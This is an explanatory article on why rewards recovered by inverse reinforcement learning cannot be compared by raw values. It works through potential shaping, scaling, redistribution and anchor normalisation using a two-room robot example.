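# Why rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning cannot be compared directly, and what evaluators use instead

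## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers and what an evaluator has to check

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. The goals are expressed as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, high for what the agent seeks and low for what it avoids. Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a model helicopter difficult manoeuvres, to recommend driving routes and, more recently, to infer what goals language models have acquired through training.

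Anyone who uses inverse reinforcement learning needs to check whether the reward function it returns is any good. They can't do this by comparing its values directly with those of the reward the agent actually pursued, because many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. The right test depends on what the reward will be used for.

### From reward to behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, by trial and error, for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Its usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions it can take. Transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. This chance doesn't depend on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" refers to. The reward function r(s, a) gives the reward at each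 step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they come.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along a course of behaviour, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards, and the action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and carries on with its policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return there is. Its values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

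V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, left and right. It has two actions, "stay", which always keeps it in the same room, and "switch", which always takes it to the other. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Reward A is 1 for every step that begins in the right room and 0 for every step that begins in the left. A robot that stays in the right room forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the left room, the best it can do is switch at once, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it waits one step before switching, it gets 8.1. The optimal policy is therefore to switch when in the left room and stay when in the right.

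That is the forward problem, in which the reward is given and the policy is computed from it. It assumes someone can write the reward down. This is easy in chess, where a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. But nobody knows exactly what reward to write for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, examples that Rawat and Rust (2026) borrow from earlier work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

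### From behaviour back to reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the states, actions and transitions are given, but the reward is not. The method instead receives demonstrations, which are the recorded states and actions of an agent called the demonstrator. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains these demonstrations. The true reward is the one the demonstrator pursues. An evaluator knows it only in benchmarks, where someone has trained the demonstrator on a chosen reward and then hidden it. The recovered reward is the one the method returns.

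In machine learning, the problem goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Russell had already noticed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They then gave three algorithms for choosing among those rewards, the last of which needs only a finite batch of recorded behaviour. They intended this work to help in acquiring skills from experts and in finding out what natural systems optimise.

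Economists developed this approach earlier and call it dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine going with routine maintenance or paid a large one-off cost to replace it. Rust used these decisions to estimate the payoff function that Zurcher was most likely maximising. A set of course notes, *Rust (1987) Part 1*, introduces the exercise as inverse reinforcement learning by another name. Four decades later, Rawat and Rust find that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same mathematics, but that economists mostly want to know how people would behave if a tax or a price changed, while machine learning researchers mostly want to train an agent.

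### Two models of the demonstrator

Inferring reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. The simpler assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that in every state it takes an action with the highest Q. This assumption fails easily on real records. If the robot leaves the right room even once, the assumption rules out reward A and any other reward that makes staying there strictly better. People often make such mistakes, so a batch of human demonstrations may well fit no reward except trivial ones, such as zero everywhere.

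Most current methods therefore assume a soft-optimal demonstrator, one that maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. At each step it collects r(s, a) + σH, where H is the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one particular action and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The number σ sets how much the bonus weighs. The policy that maximises this sum has a simple form:

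π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

with the sum running over all the actions a′ available in s. Q here is a "soft" action value, which counts future bonuses as well as future rewards. Better actions are likelier, and no action has probability zero.

For the robot with reward A, the action that leads to the right room (switching from the left, staying on the right) has a Q that is 0.9 higher than the other action's, whichever room the robot is in. The formula makes the robot choose that action 71% of the time when σ = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time when σ = 0.1. As σ shrinks towards zero the robot becomes optimal, and as σ grows the probability of each action approaches 50%. If we know that σ = 1, we can invert the formula to get the 0.9 gap between the two action values from an observed 71%, but this does not yet give us a reward.

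Researchers disagree about what the randomness represents. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a way to model mistakes, where the demonstrator means to take the better action but sometimes doesn't. Economists derive the same formula without mistakes, by assuming that each option carries an extra payoff that the decision maker sees and the observer does not. Zurcher, for example, may have heard a rattle that was never recorded in the logbook. If these hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is commonly used to model extreme values, an observer can't distinguish a perfectly consistent maximiser from a soft-optimal agent. Rawat and Rust are puzzled about why a person would value entropy for its own sake. Both explanations predict the same choice frequencies, so those frequencies can't be used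 to choose between them. The difference hardly matters for copying behaviour, but it matters a good deal for judging whether a surprising choice was an error or a sensible response to something unrecorded.

### How the main methods pick one reward

Since the demonstrations leave many candidates standing, every method needs a rule for choosing among them. Four families of rule dominate.

Maximum-margin methods choose the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Ng and Russell formulate this as a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. Later versions write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from the next car, and look for weights that separate the demonstrator's discounted feature totals from those of every other policy tried so far. The weakness of these methods is that they need a single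 reward under which the demonstrator clearly does best, but real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the demonstrator cared about.

Bayesian methods initially return a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They combine a prior probability for each reward with the likelihood of the demonstrations under it. The original version, from 2007, used the action values of a fully optimal agent in the exponential formula above, so its modelled demonstrator makes errors but does not plan for them. Bayesian methods keep every compatible reward to which the prior gave some weight, but they require a lot of computation. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer knew only of cases where they had been shown to work in fairly simple environments, such as small ones with finitely many states. Rawat and Rust report a result connecting Bayesian methods to the early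 maximum-margin method, which is that the maximum-margin answer is the single most probable reward under a particular prior that favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

Maximum-entropy methods choose the most random policy whose feature totals match the demonstrator's, so as to assume nothing beyond what the data require. That policy is soft-optimal for a certain reward, whose weights the calculation also produces. In practice, the algorithm repeatedly solves the forward problem for the current weights, adds up the features that the resulting policy collects, and compares the totals with the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator spends more time in the right room than the simulated robot does, the weight on the right room goes up. The loop ends when the totals match, and the final weights are also the ones that make the recorded actions most probable.

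Instead of feature totals, adversarial methods use two neural networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from those of a policy in training, and the policy learns to produce steps that the discriminator misclassifies as the demonstrator's. The best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning, yields a policy but no usable reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) observe in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart and outputs 0.5 for everything. To recover a reward, they fix the discriminator's form as exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action. One component of f then serves as the recovered reward.

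### Four purposes, four checks

Arora and Doshi give two reasons not to compare rewards directly by their numerical values. They note that rescaling a reward changes its values but not the optimal behaviour, and that two rewards that differ at only a few actions can produce quite different behaviour. The numerical distance between two rewards is therefore a poor guide to how much the resulting behaviour differs. An evaluator can instead check whether a reward serves its intended purpose, and people have used recovered rewards for at least four purposes.

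Imitation is the least demanding use of a recovered reward, because the reward is only a means of finding a policy that does as well as the demonstrator. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that its algorithm ends with a policy whose performance, measured by the demonstrator's own unknown reward, comes close to the demonstrator's. The paper also acknowledged that "we may never recover the expert's reward function". Evaluators therefore score the policy under the true reward, usually on a scale from random behaviour to the demonstrator's. A good score shows that the policy performs well, but it is weak evidence about the recovered reward, because generative adversarial imitation learning can earn a good score without returning a reward at all.

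A second use of a recovered reward is to train a new agent. In the helicopter work, researchers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million map trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24%. *rePIRL* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, gives a further motive for recovering a reward. Unlike a policy, a reward can be added to other rewards, for instance to improve a model on questions that the demonstrator handles badly. For all these purposes, the reward has to work without the policy it was learned with. A new agent will also reach states that the demonstrator never visited, where the demonstrations give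 little evidence of what the reward should be. The evaluator should therefore train a new agent on the reward and see how it behaves.

If a reward will be used to predict behaviour in a changed environment, an evaluator has to test it in one, by altering the transitions or the available choices and comparing the predicted behaviour with what the demonstrator actually does there. Economists made this kind of prediction for Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with too little variation for past data to show what a cut would do. They estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, simulated other rates, and concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce emissions. An early maximum-entropy study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh did not test predictions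 in a changed environment. It correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing, but those routes ran through the same city under the same conditions, so a method could do well on them by learning habits.

The last job is to explain what the demonstrator wants. Research on inverse reinforcement learning has had this aim from the start, when the demonstrators were people and animals. An evaluator cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an explanation is right, because rival explanations may predict the same behaviour. The evaluator therefore has to compare the reward functions themselves, using a measure that ignores irrelevant differences between them.

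Language models are now a prominent case. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and only the reward is missing. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with models that developers had tuned on a learned score of human approval. It trains a network to distinguish each tuned model's answer from answers the same model gave before tuning. The recovered reward correlated at 0.89 or higher with the score used in tuning, and policies newly trained on it won about half of their comparisons with the tuned models, as a faithful copy should. Computing the correlation required the original score, which an auditor of somebody else's model would seldom have.

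## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

The two-room robot is small enough that whole reward functions fit in a short table. Call the rooms L and R and the actions stay and move, and keep the discount factor at 0.9. Only four steps can ever happen. Reward A now pays 1 for every step that ends in R, whereas the version in the previous section paid for steps that began there. (The two versions turn out to be equivalent, for a reason that comes up under scaling.)

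| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L→L (stay) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L→R (move) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| R→R (stay) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R→L (move) | 0 | −10 | −5 |

Reward A looks like a preference for the right room, R. Reward B looks different because it gives a large bonus for entering R, nothing for being there, and an equally large penalty for leaving. Reward C is the same as A but adds a penalty of 5 for leaving R.

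All three rewards have the same optimal policy, which is to move when in L and stay when in R. Under A, this policy has a return of 10 from either room, and departing from it for one step lowers the return by 1. Under B, a robot in L receives 10 if it moves at once, and waiting a step reduces this to 9. Once in R, it does best to stay and receive 0, because leaving and coming back yields −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. Under C, leaving R for one step lowers the return by 6. A reward of zero everywhere also fits the policy, since it makes every policy optimal.

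The Euclidean distance between two rewards does not show whether they rank policies in the same order. If each reward is treated as a list of four numbers, A is about 13.5 from B and only 5 from C, yet B ranks every possible policy in the same order as A, and C does not. Starting from L, a robot that moves at every step earns 5.26 under both A and B, and a robot that never moves earns 0. Under C the first robot earns −18.4 and the second still earns 0, so C ranks never moving above always moving. Two rewards can also be very close and rank all policies in opposite orders, as 0.01·A and −0.01·A do at a distance of about 0.03.

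### The condition for a policy to be optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats the existence of many fitting rewards, which it calls degeneracy, as the key issue of the whole problem. Its authors worked out exactly which rewards fit in the simplest case, where the demonstrator is optimal and the reward r(s) depends only on the state. Write P* for the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and Pₐ for the matrix when the agent takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal if and only if

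(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a,

where r is the list of state rewards, I is the identity matrix and the inequality has to hold in every state.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, starts the derivation from the Bellman equation. The chosen action must have the highest Q in each state, but r(s) adds the same amount to every action's Q, so it drops out. The chosen action must therefore lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Since V = r + γP*V, multiplying the rewards by (I − γP*)⁻¹ gives the values.

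For the robot, the condition reduces to V(R) ≥ V(L). Since V(R) = 10·r(R) and V(L) = r(L) + 9·r(R), this means r(R) ≥ r(L). Half of all possible pairs (r(R), r(L)) satisfy this and so explain the robot's behaviour, including (1, 0), (1000, 999), (−3, −100) and (0, 0).

The same reasoning covers rewards that depend on the whole step, as A, B and C do. The robot's policy is optimal if and only if two quantities are at least zero:

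in L: 0.1·r(L→R) + 0.9·r(R→R) − r(L→L)

in R: 1.9·r(R→R) − 0.9·r(L→R) − r(R→L)

The loss in each room is the return the robot would give up by taking the wrong action there once and then going back to its policy. The two losses are 1 and 1 under both A and B, 1 and 6 under C, and 0 and 0 under the zero reward. Someone observing an optimal robot can infer that neither loss is negative, but not how large the losses are.

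Rewards that fit the behaviour are also easy to construct. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest giving a positive reward for whatever the demonstrator does in each state and zero for anything else. They don't mention that the positive reward should be the same in every state. If the robot got 1000 for moving out of L and 0.001 for staying in R, it would do better to move back and forth between the rooms. With a positive reward of 1 in every state, this method produces A. So even A can be interpreted as a liking for the right room or for this particular routine.

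### Why potential shaping is harmless

Reward B comes from A by potential shaping. Choose a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 10, a step into R gains 9, a step spent in R loses 1, and a step out of R loses 10. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that such a change never alters which policies are optimal. The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Along any course of behaviour s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with original return G, the new return is

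G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If the sum stops after n steps, a remainder γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over, but it shrinks to zero as n grows because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Therefore

G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

Because the agent doesn't choose where it starts, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank. A robot that starts in R and stays there earns 10 under A and 0 under B, a difference of Φ(R). A robot that starts in L and follows the optimal policy earns 10 under both, because Φ(L) is zero.

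The added term can be treated as a reward in its own right. For B it is 0, 9, −1 and −10 on the four steps, in the table's order. A robot that starts in R and collects only this reward gets a discounted total of −10 whatever it does. If it stays put, it loses 1 per step forever; if it leaves for good, it loses 10 at once; if it shuttles, its gains and losses add up to the same total. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves more generally that adding a term F is harmless for every original reward exactly when all policies are optimal under F alone. One direction follows from the case where the original reward is zero. All policies are then optimal, and the new reward is F, so if F is harmless, all policies must be optimal under F.

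Bonuses of any other form can change which behaviour is best, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in hand-designed rewards to them. Suppose someone adds a bonus of 2 to reward A for each move from L to R, to help the robot learn faster. Starting from L, moving to R and staying there is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. Shuttling between L and R forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so the robot shuttles. With a potential-based bonus, the robot would lose the bonus again each time it left R.

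Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, but only if the task goes on forever. For example, adding 1 corresponds to Φ = −10 in both rooms. If episodes end, the potential of the final state has to be zero, and an extra 1 per step would reward the agent for taking longer to finish.

The shaping formula contains the discount factor but no transition probabilities, so *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards related by shaping as equivalent even when the environment's dynamics change. Its method searches for the shaped version of a learned reward that is easiest to read. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), any change other than shaping and positive scaling may lead to suboptimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. Evaluators often know enough about the environment to make such assumptions,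 and then more kinds of change are harmless.

### Positive scaling and next-state redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which changes all returns in proportion and keeps their order. (A negative multiplier would reverse the order, and zero would make all returns equal.) Scaling and shaping together account for the difference between the two versions of A. Multiplying the current version by 0.9 and shaping it with Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = −1 gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in R and 0 for each that begins in L, as in the earlier version.

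The other harmless change redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, so it needs some randomness in the environment. Suppose the door out of L sticks, so that "move" gets the robot through only 80% of the time. Reward A gives 1 for arriving in R, so moving from L earns 0.8 on average. A different reward could give nothing for getting through and 4 for finding the door stuck, and the average would still be 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The robot chooses whether to move but can't control whether the door sticks, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, even though the second suggests that the robot's goal is to find the door stuck.

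*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of change, here called next-state redistribution, as S′-redistribution. It covers any change to the rewards for an action's possible outcomes that keeps the expected reward for that state and action the same. It also allows any change to the rewards for outcomes that cannot happen. When the door works, choosing "stay" in L never takes the robot to R, so the reward for that transition could be a million without affecting the robot's behaviour. A raw distance that included this entry could therefore be huge even when two rewards explain the same behaviour.

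Much of the earlier theory misses this ambiguity because it uses rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Such rewards already average over outcomes, so there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the analyses by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues both miss some structure for this reason. The ambiguity matters because redistribution, unlike shaping, depends on the transition probabilities. Oiling the hinge changes those probabilities, so the two rewards for moving are no longer equivalent. The same problem arises when rewards are tested in changed environments.

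### What a noisy demonstrator gives away

An optimal robot behaves identically under A, B and C. A soft-optimal robot, which sometimes takes the worse action, behaves differently under C. With σ = 1, a robot pursuing A moves to R from L, or stays in R, 73% of the time. A robot pursuing C stays in R 99.6% of the time but moves there from L only 65% of the time. R is slightly less attractive under C because this robot values randomness, and the large penalty for leaving R means that acting randomly there would lose a lot of reward. Watching twenty steps in R would usually show whether a robot was pursuing A or C, because a robot pursuing A would stay for all twenty only about one time in 500.

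B's soft-optimal policy, however, is the same 73% in both rooms, so no amount of data will separate B from A. Kang (2026) gives a short proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Shaping lowers the soft action value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the factor exp(−Φ(s)/σ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the soft-optimal policy and cancels.

In the other direction, Cao and colleagues give a recipe for every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy. Choose any function v of the state whatsoever. There is then exactly one reward r(s, a) under which the observed policy π is soft-optimal and v is its value function:

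r(s, a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)

With the robot's 73% and 27% and σ = 1, this formula gives reward A if v is 13.13 in both rooms, and reward B if v is 13.13 in L and 3.13 in R. If v is zero in both rooms, the formula gives A with 1.31 subtracted from every entry. Observing the policy gives no reason to favour one v over another.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. The robot has two actions in each of two states, so its reward has four entries. The policy gives one independent probability per state, so it provides two constraints and leaves two unknowns. In general, one unknown remains per state, however many actions there are. Cao and colleagues explain that these unknowns remain because behaviour depends only on action values, which combine the immediate reward with the value of future states.

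An observer who knows σ also learns the reward's scale. Doubling A while keeping σ at 1 raises the 73% to 88%. If σ is unknown, the observer cannot recover the scale, because doubling both the reward and σ leaves the policy unchanged.

Noisy demonstrators are more informative than optimal ones only because they make mistakes. An observer can learn how bad a wrong action is only by seeing how rarely the demonstrator takes it. Under C the robot leaves R about once in 275 steps, so a long record gives some evidence of the fine of 5. A thousand steps would hardly distinguish a fine of 10 from a fine of 50, because neither robot is likely to leave R at all. Even under A, a robot with σ = 0.1 takes the wrong action only about once in 22,000 steps. In practice such a robot is as uninformative as an optimal one, although in theory its policy distinguishes A from C.

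### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues extended this analysis to other kinds of data. For each kind, they asked which changes to the reward would leave even an unlimited amount of data unchanged. The table gives their main results, and the last two columns apply them to the robot.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Separates B from A? | Separates C from A? |
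|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | No | No |
| Soft-optimal policy | Shaping; next-state redistribution | No | Yes |
| Trajectories of a soft-optimal demonstrator | Shaping; redistribution; any change to steps out of reach from the start | No | Yes |
| Trajectories of an optimal demonstrator that miss some states | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in visited states; almost any change elsewhere | No | No |
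| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible steps only | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one potential for all starting states; changes to steps out of reach | Only if the robot can start in either room | Yes |

The condition on the optimal policy is strong because it requires the demonstrator to take every optimal action some of the time, so that an observer can treat any action it never takes as strictly worse. This rules out the all-zero reward, which Ng and Russell's condition allows. A real demonstrator may not meet the requirement, since someone with two equally good routes to work may always take the same one. Even with the condition, a very large set of rewards explains the same behaviour. One can choose any new value for each state, adjust the rewards so that the optimal actions attain those values exactly, and let every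 other action fall short by any amount. C differs from A in this way.

Even more rewards fit the behaviour when the record leaves out some states. Suppose it shows an optimal robot that started in R and never left. The rewards in L could then be almost anything, as long as leaving R is still worse than staying. For example, let the reward for staying in L be 100 a step, so that being there is worth 1,000, and let the reward for moving from R to L be −900. For a robot in R, going to L is then worth −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, while staying is worth 10. This reward fits the record, yet under it a robot that started in L would stay there forever. In principle, a soft-optimal demonstrator leaves no such gap, because it eventually visits every state it can reach.

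Comparisons are a different kind of evidence, in which a person sees two recordings of behaviour and says which is better, usually with some chance of error. In the model used for the table, the odds of preferring one recording depend exponentially on the difference between the two returns. Suppose the judge compares a single step from L to R with a single step spent in R. If the judge's reward is A, both steps have reward 1 and the judge picks either half the time. If it is B, the rewards are 10 and 0, and with the noise parameter at 1 the judge picks the step from L to R more than 99.99% of the time. Short fragments can distinguish B from A because they end before the terms of the telescoping sum have cancelled. Whole trajectories that all begin in L cannot, because the terms cancel by the end.

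Noise in the judge's comparisons also helps identify the reward. A judge who never errs reveals only which return is higher, and Skalse and colleagues show that this can be too little even to find an optimal policy. Suppose a one-off choice is between a certain payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 2 with a chance of 30% and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.6 on average, so the certain payment is better. If the prize is 10 instead, the gamble is worth 3 and becomes the better choice, yet an error-free judge still ranks the three outcomes in the same order: nothing, the certain payment, the prize. With noisy judgements, the error rates would reveal how much larger the prize is, but only if the errors follow the assumed formula, and there is little reason to expect that of people.

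Most of these data sources, including optimal trajectories, are sufficient for an evaluator who only wants an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from. They may not be sufficient if the evaluator also needs the reward for other purposes.

### When two rewards rank all policies alike

Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the order of the other policies matters too. Among poor policies, where training may stall, C ranks a robot that never leaves L above one that moves at every step, while A ranks them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues left open which rewards rank all policies in the same order, and Skalse and Abate (2022) answered this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can reach every state, two rewards give the same ranking if and only if some combination of potential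 shaping, positive scaling and next-state redistribution turns one into the other. From here on, "equivalent" rewards are those that rank all policies in the same order.

Each of these changes preserves the order of policies, which proves one half of the theorem. The other half, that no other change does, follows from writing a policy's expected return as a sum over states and actions. Each term is the expected reward for taking an action in a state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, discounted over time. The sum depends only on expected rewards, so redistribution leaves it unchanged. The return is linear in these frequencies, and two linear functions can rank all achievable frequencies alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term F that gives every policy the same total. All actions in a state s must then have the same value V(s) under F, so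 the expected reward from F is V(s) minus the discounted expected value of the next state, which is shaping with Φ = −V.

By the theorem, a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, both of which preserve the ordering of policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that any method based on a soft-optimal model will learn a reward that orders policies the same way as the true one, so long as the model of the demonstrator is correct. If a method returned B when the true reward was A, the difference would not matter in this environment, and an evaluator who subtracted the two tables and reported an error of 13.5 would be mistaken. The distances described in later sections avoid this problem by ignoring shaping. No comparable result holds for optimal demonstrators, since A and C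 share an optimal policy but order the other policies differently.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed model of how reward produces behaviour. People do not choose actions by a softmax over perfectly computed values, and if the model is wrong, the recovered reward can fall outside the set of equivalent rewards.

### How far the results now extend

The first versions of these theorems covered finite tables like the robot's. Kang states the shaping result for finitely many actions and state spaces that may be continuous, and the result also holds for the economists' model with hidden payoffs. Economists, including Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, had described the ambiguity by 2002. They usually remove it with an anchor normalisation, such as treating the reward of one action as known in every state.

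*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also covers continuous actions, such as a robot's torques or a car's steering angle. For tasks of fixed length and soft-optimal demonstrators, two rewards produce the same distribution of demonstrations exactly when they differ by shaping, ignoring differences at states and actions that the demonstrator visits with probability zero.

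Their result is especially useful when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Some combined changes to the weights then have no effect on the demonstrations, and these are exactly the directions in which the training objective is flat. The flat directions are the same at every setting of the weights, so an evaluator can compute them once and know which combinations the data cannot determine. For example, the discounted robot's reward could have one weight for starting a step in R and another for ending a step there. Raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 0.9 is shaping, so only a combination of the two weights is recoverable.

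Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Their measure excludes error along flat directions. Ten times as many demonstrations will therefore cut the measured error to about a tenth but leave the uncertainty along the flat directions unchanged.

The ambiguity is a bigger problem in games, because an agent's surroundings include other agents who adapt. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who set a patrol and poachers who see it. If the leader never changes its policy, the follower's choices reveal only its average payoff against that policy, and only up to a constant.

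Suppose rangers divide their time evenly between a northern and a southern site. One poacher earns 4 at an unguarded site and nothing at a guarded one, while another earns 2 at either site, guarded or not. Both average 2 at each site, so they behave identically under this patrol. If all the rangers go north, the first poacher will almost always go south, while the second's behaviour won't change. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method based on observing a single fixed pair of policies can guarantee the leader (here, the rangers) a nearly optimal policy with probability above one half, even with unlimited observations.

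## Adding assumptions or data to narrow the set of rewards

To compare two recovered rewards directly, an evaluator must first remove the ambiguity that the demonstrations leave. For a soft-optimal demonstrator and rewards of the form r(s, a), that ambiguity amounts to one arbitrary number per state. Further assumptions or data can fix these numbers. Each approach has a drawback, and nearly all of them assume that the evaluator knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions.

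### Fixing an average reward in each state

Anchor normalisation, the economists' usual remedy, adds one condition per state. The evaluator picks a reference policy μ and a function g of the state, and requires that

Σ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s) in every state s,

where the sum runs over the actions. If μ always takes the same action, the condition simply sets that action's reward, and Rust's model of bus engines did this by giving a reference action a reward of zero. If μ takes all actions equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

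*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how to find the one reward that meets the condition. It starts from the fact that, with σ = 1, log π(a|s) is itself a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. Under this reward the soft value of every state is zero, so the future never affects the choice, and the soft-optimal policy is π. Every other candidate is log π plus some shaping. The method has three steps:

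1. Estimate π, which is an ordinary classification problem of predicting the action from the state.
2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward and compute Q(s, a), the action values of the reference policy μ under it.
3. Return r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q(s, a′) + g(s).

Suppose the robot pursues reward A and, in either room, chooses the action that leaves it in R 73% of the time. The log probability is −0.31 for that action and −1.31 for the other. If the evaluator decides that staying should be worth nothing, μ always stays and g is zero. Staying forever then has a Q of −1.31/0.1 = −13.1 in L and −3.1 in R. Moving has a Q of −3.1 in L and −13.1 in R. The third step gives 0 for staying in either room, 10 for moving out of L and −10 for moving out of R, which is reward B.

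The method correctly selects B, because B satisfies the condition and A, which assigns 1 to staying in R, doesn't. If the evaluator had instead required the rewards for the two actions in each room to average 0.5, the method would have selected A. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) makes explicit that the selected reward is the true one if the true reward satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the condition is a convention. It is still useful, because two rewards recovered in the same environment under the same condition differ only if the behaviour behind them differs.

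The choice of anchor doesn't matter for some purposes. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that log π alone gives the exact difference in return between any two policies, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. It is also enough to predict what the demonstrator would do if some actions became unavailable. It is not enough to predict the response to new transitions or a new discount factor. If the robot's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.5, a robot pursuing A would still choose the right room 73% of the time, but one pursuing B would choose it 99.3% of the time.

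Sometimes an evaluator can measure the anchor. In medicine, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply g, with standard care as μ. This would work only if the recorded outcomes were what the doctors were pursuing and were in the units that make σ equal to 1. A fixed anchor action also has to be common enough in the data. An earlier method, DeepPQR, loses accuracy when the anchor action is rare or when there are many actions. The 2025 method loses less accuracy in these cases because it can share information across actions.

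### Watching the demonstrator under two discount factors or in two environments

Extra observations can replace the anchor. Cao and colleagues proved that if two soft-optimal demonstrators share a reward but face sufficiently different transitions or discount factors, at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant.

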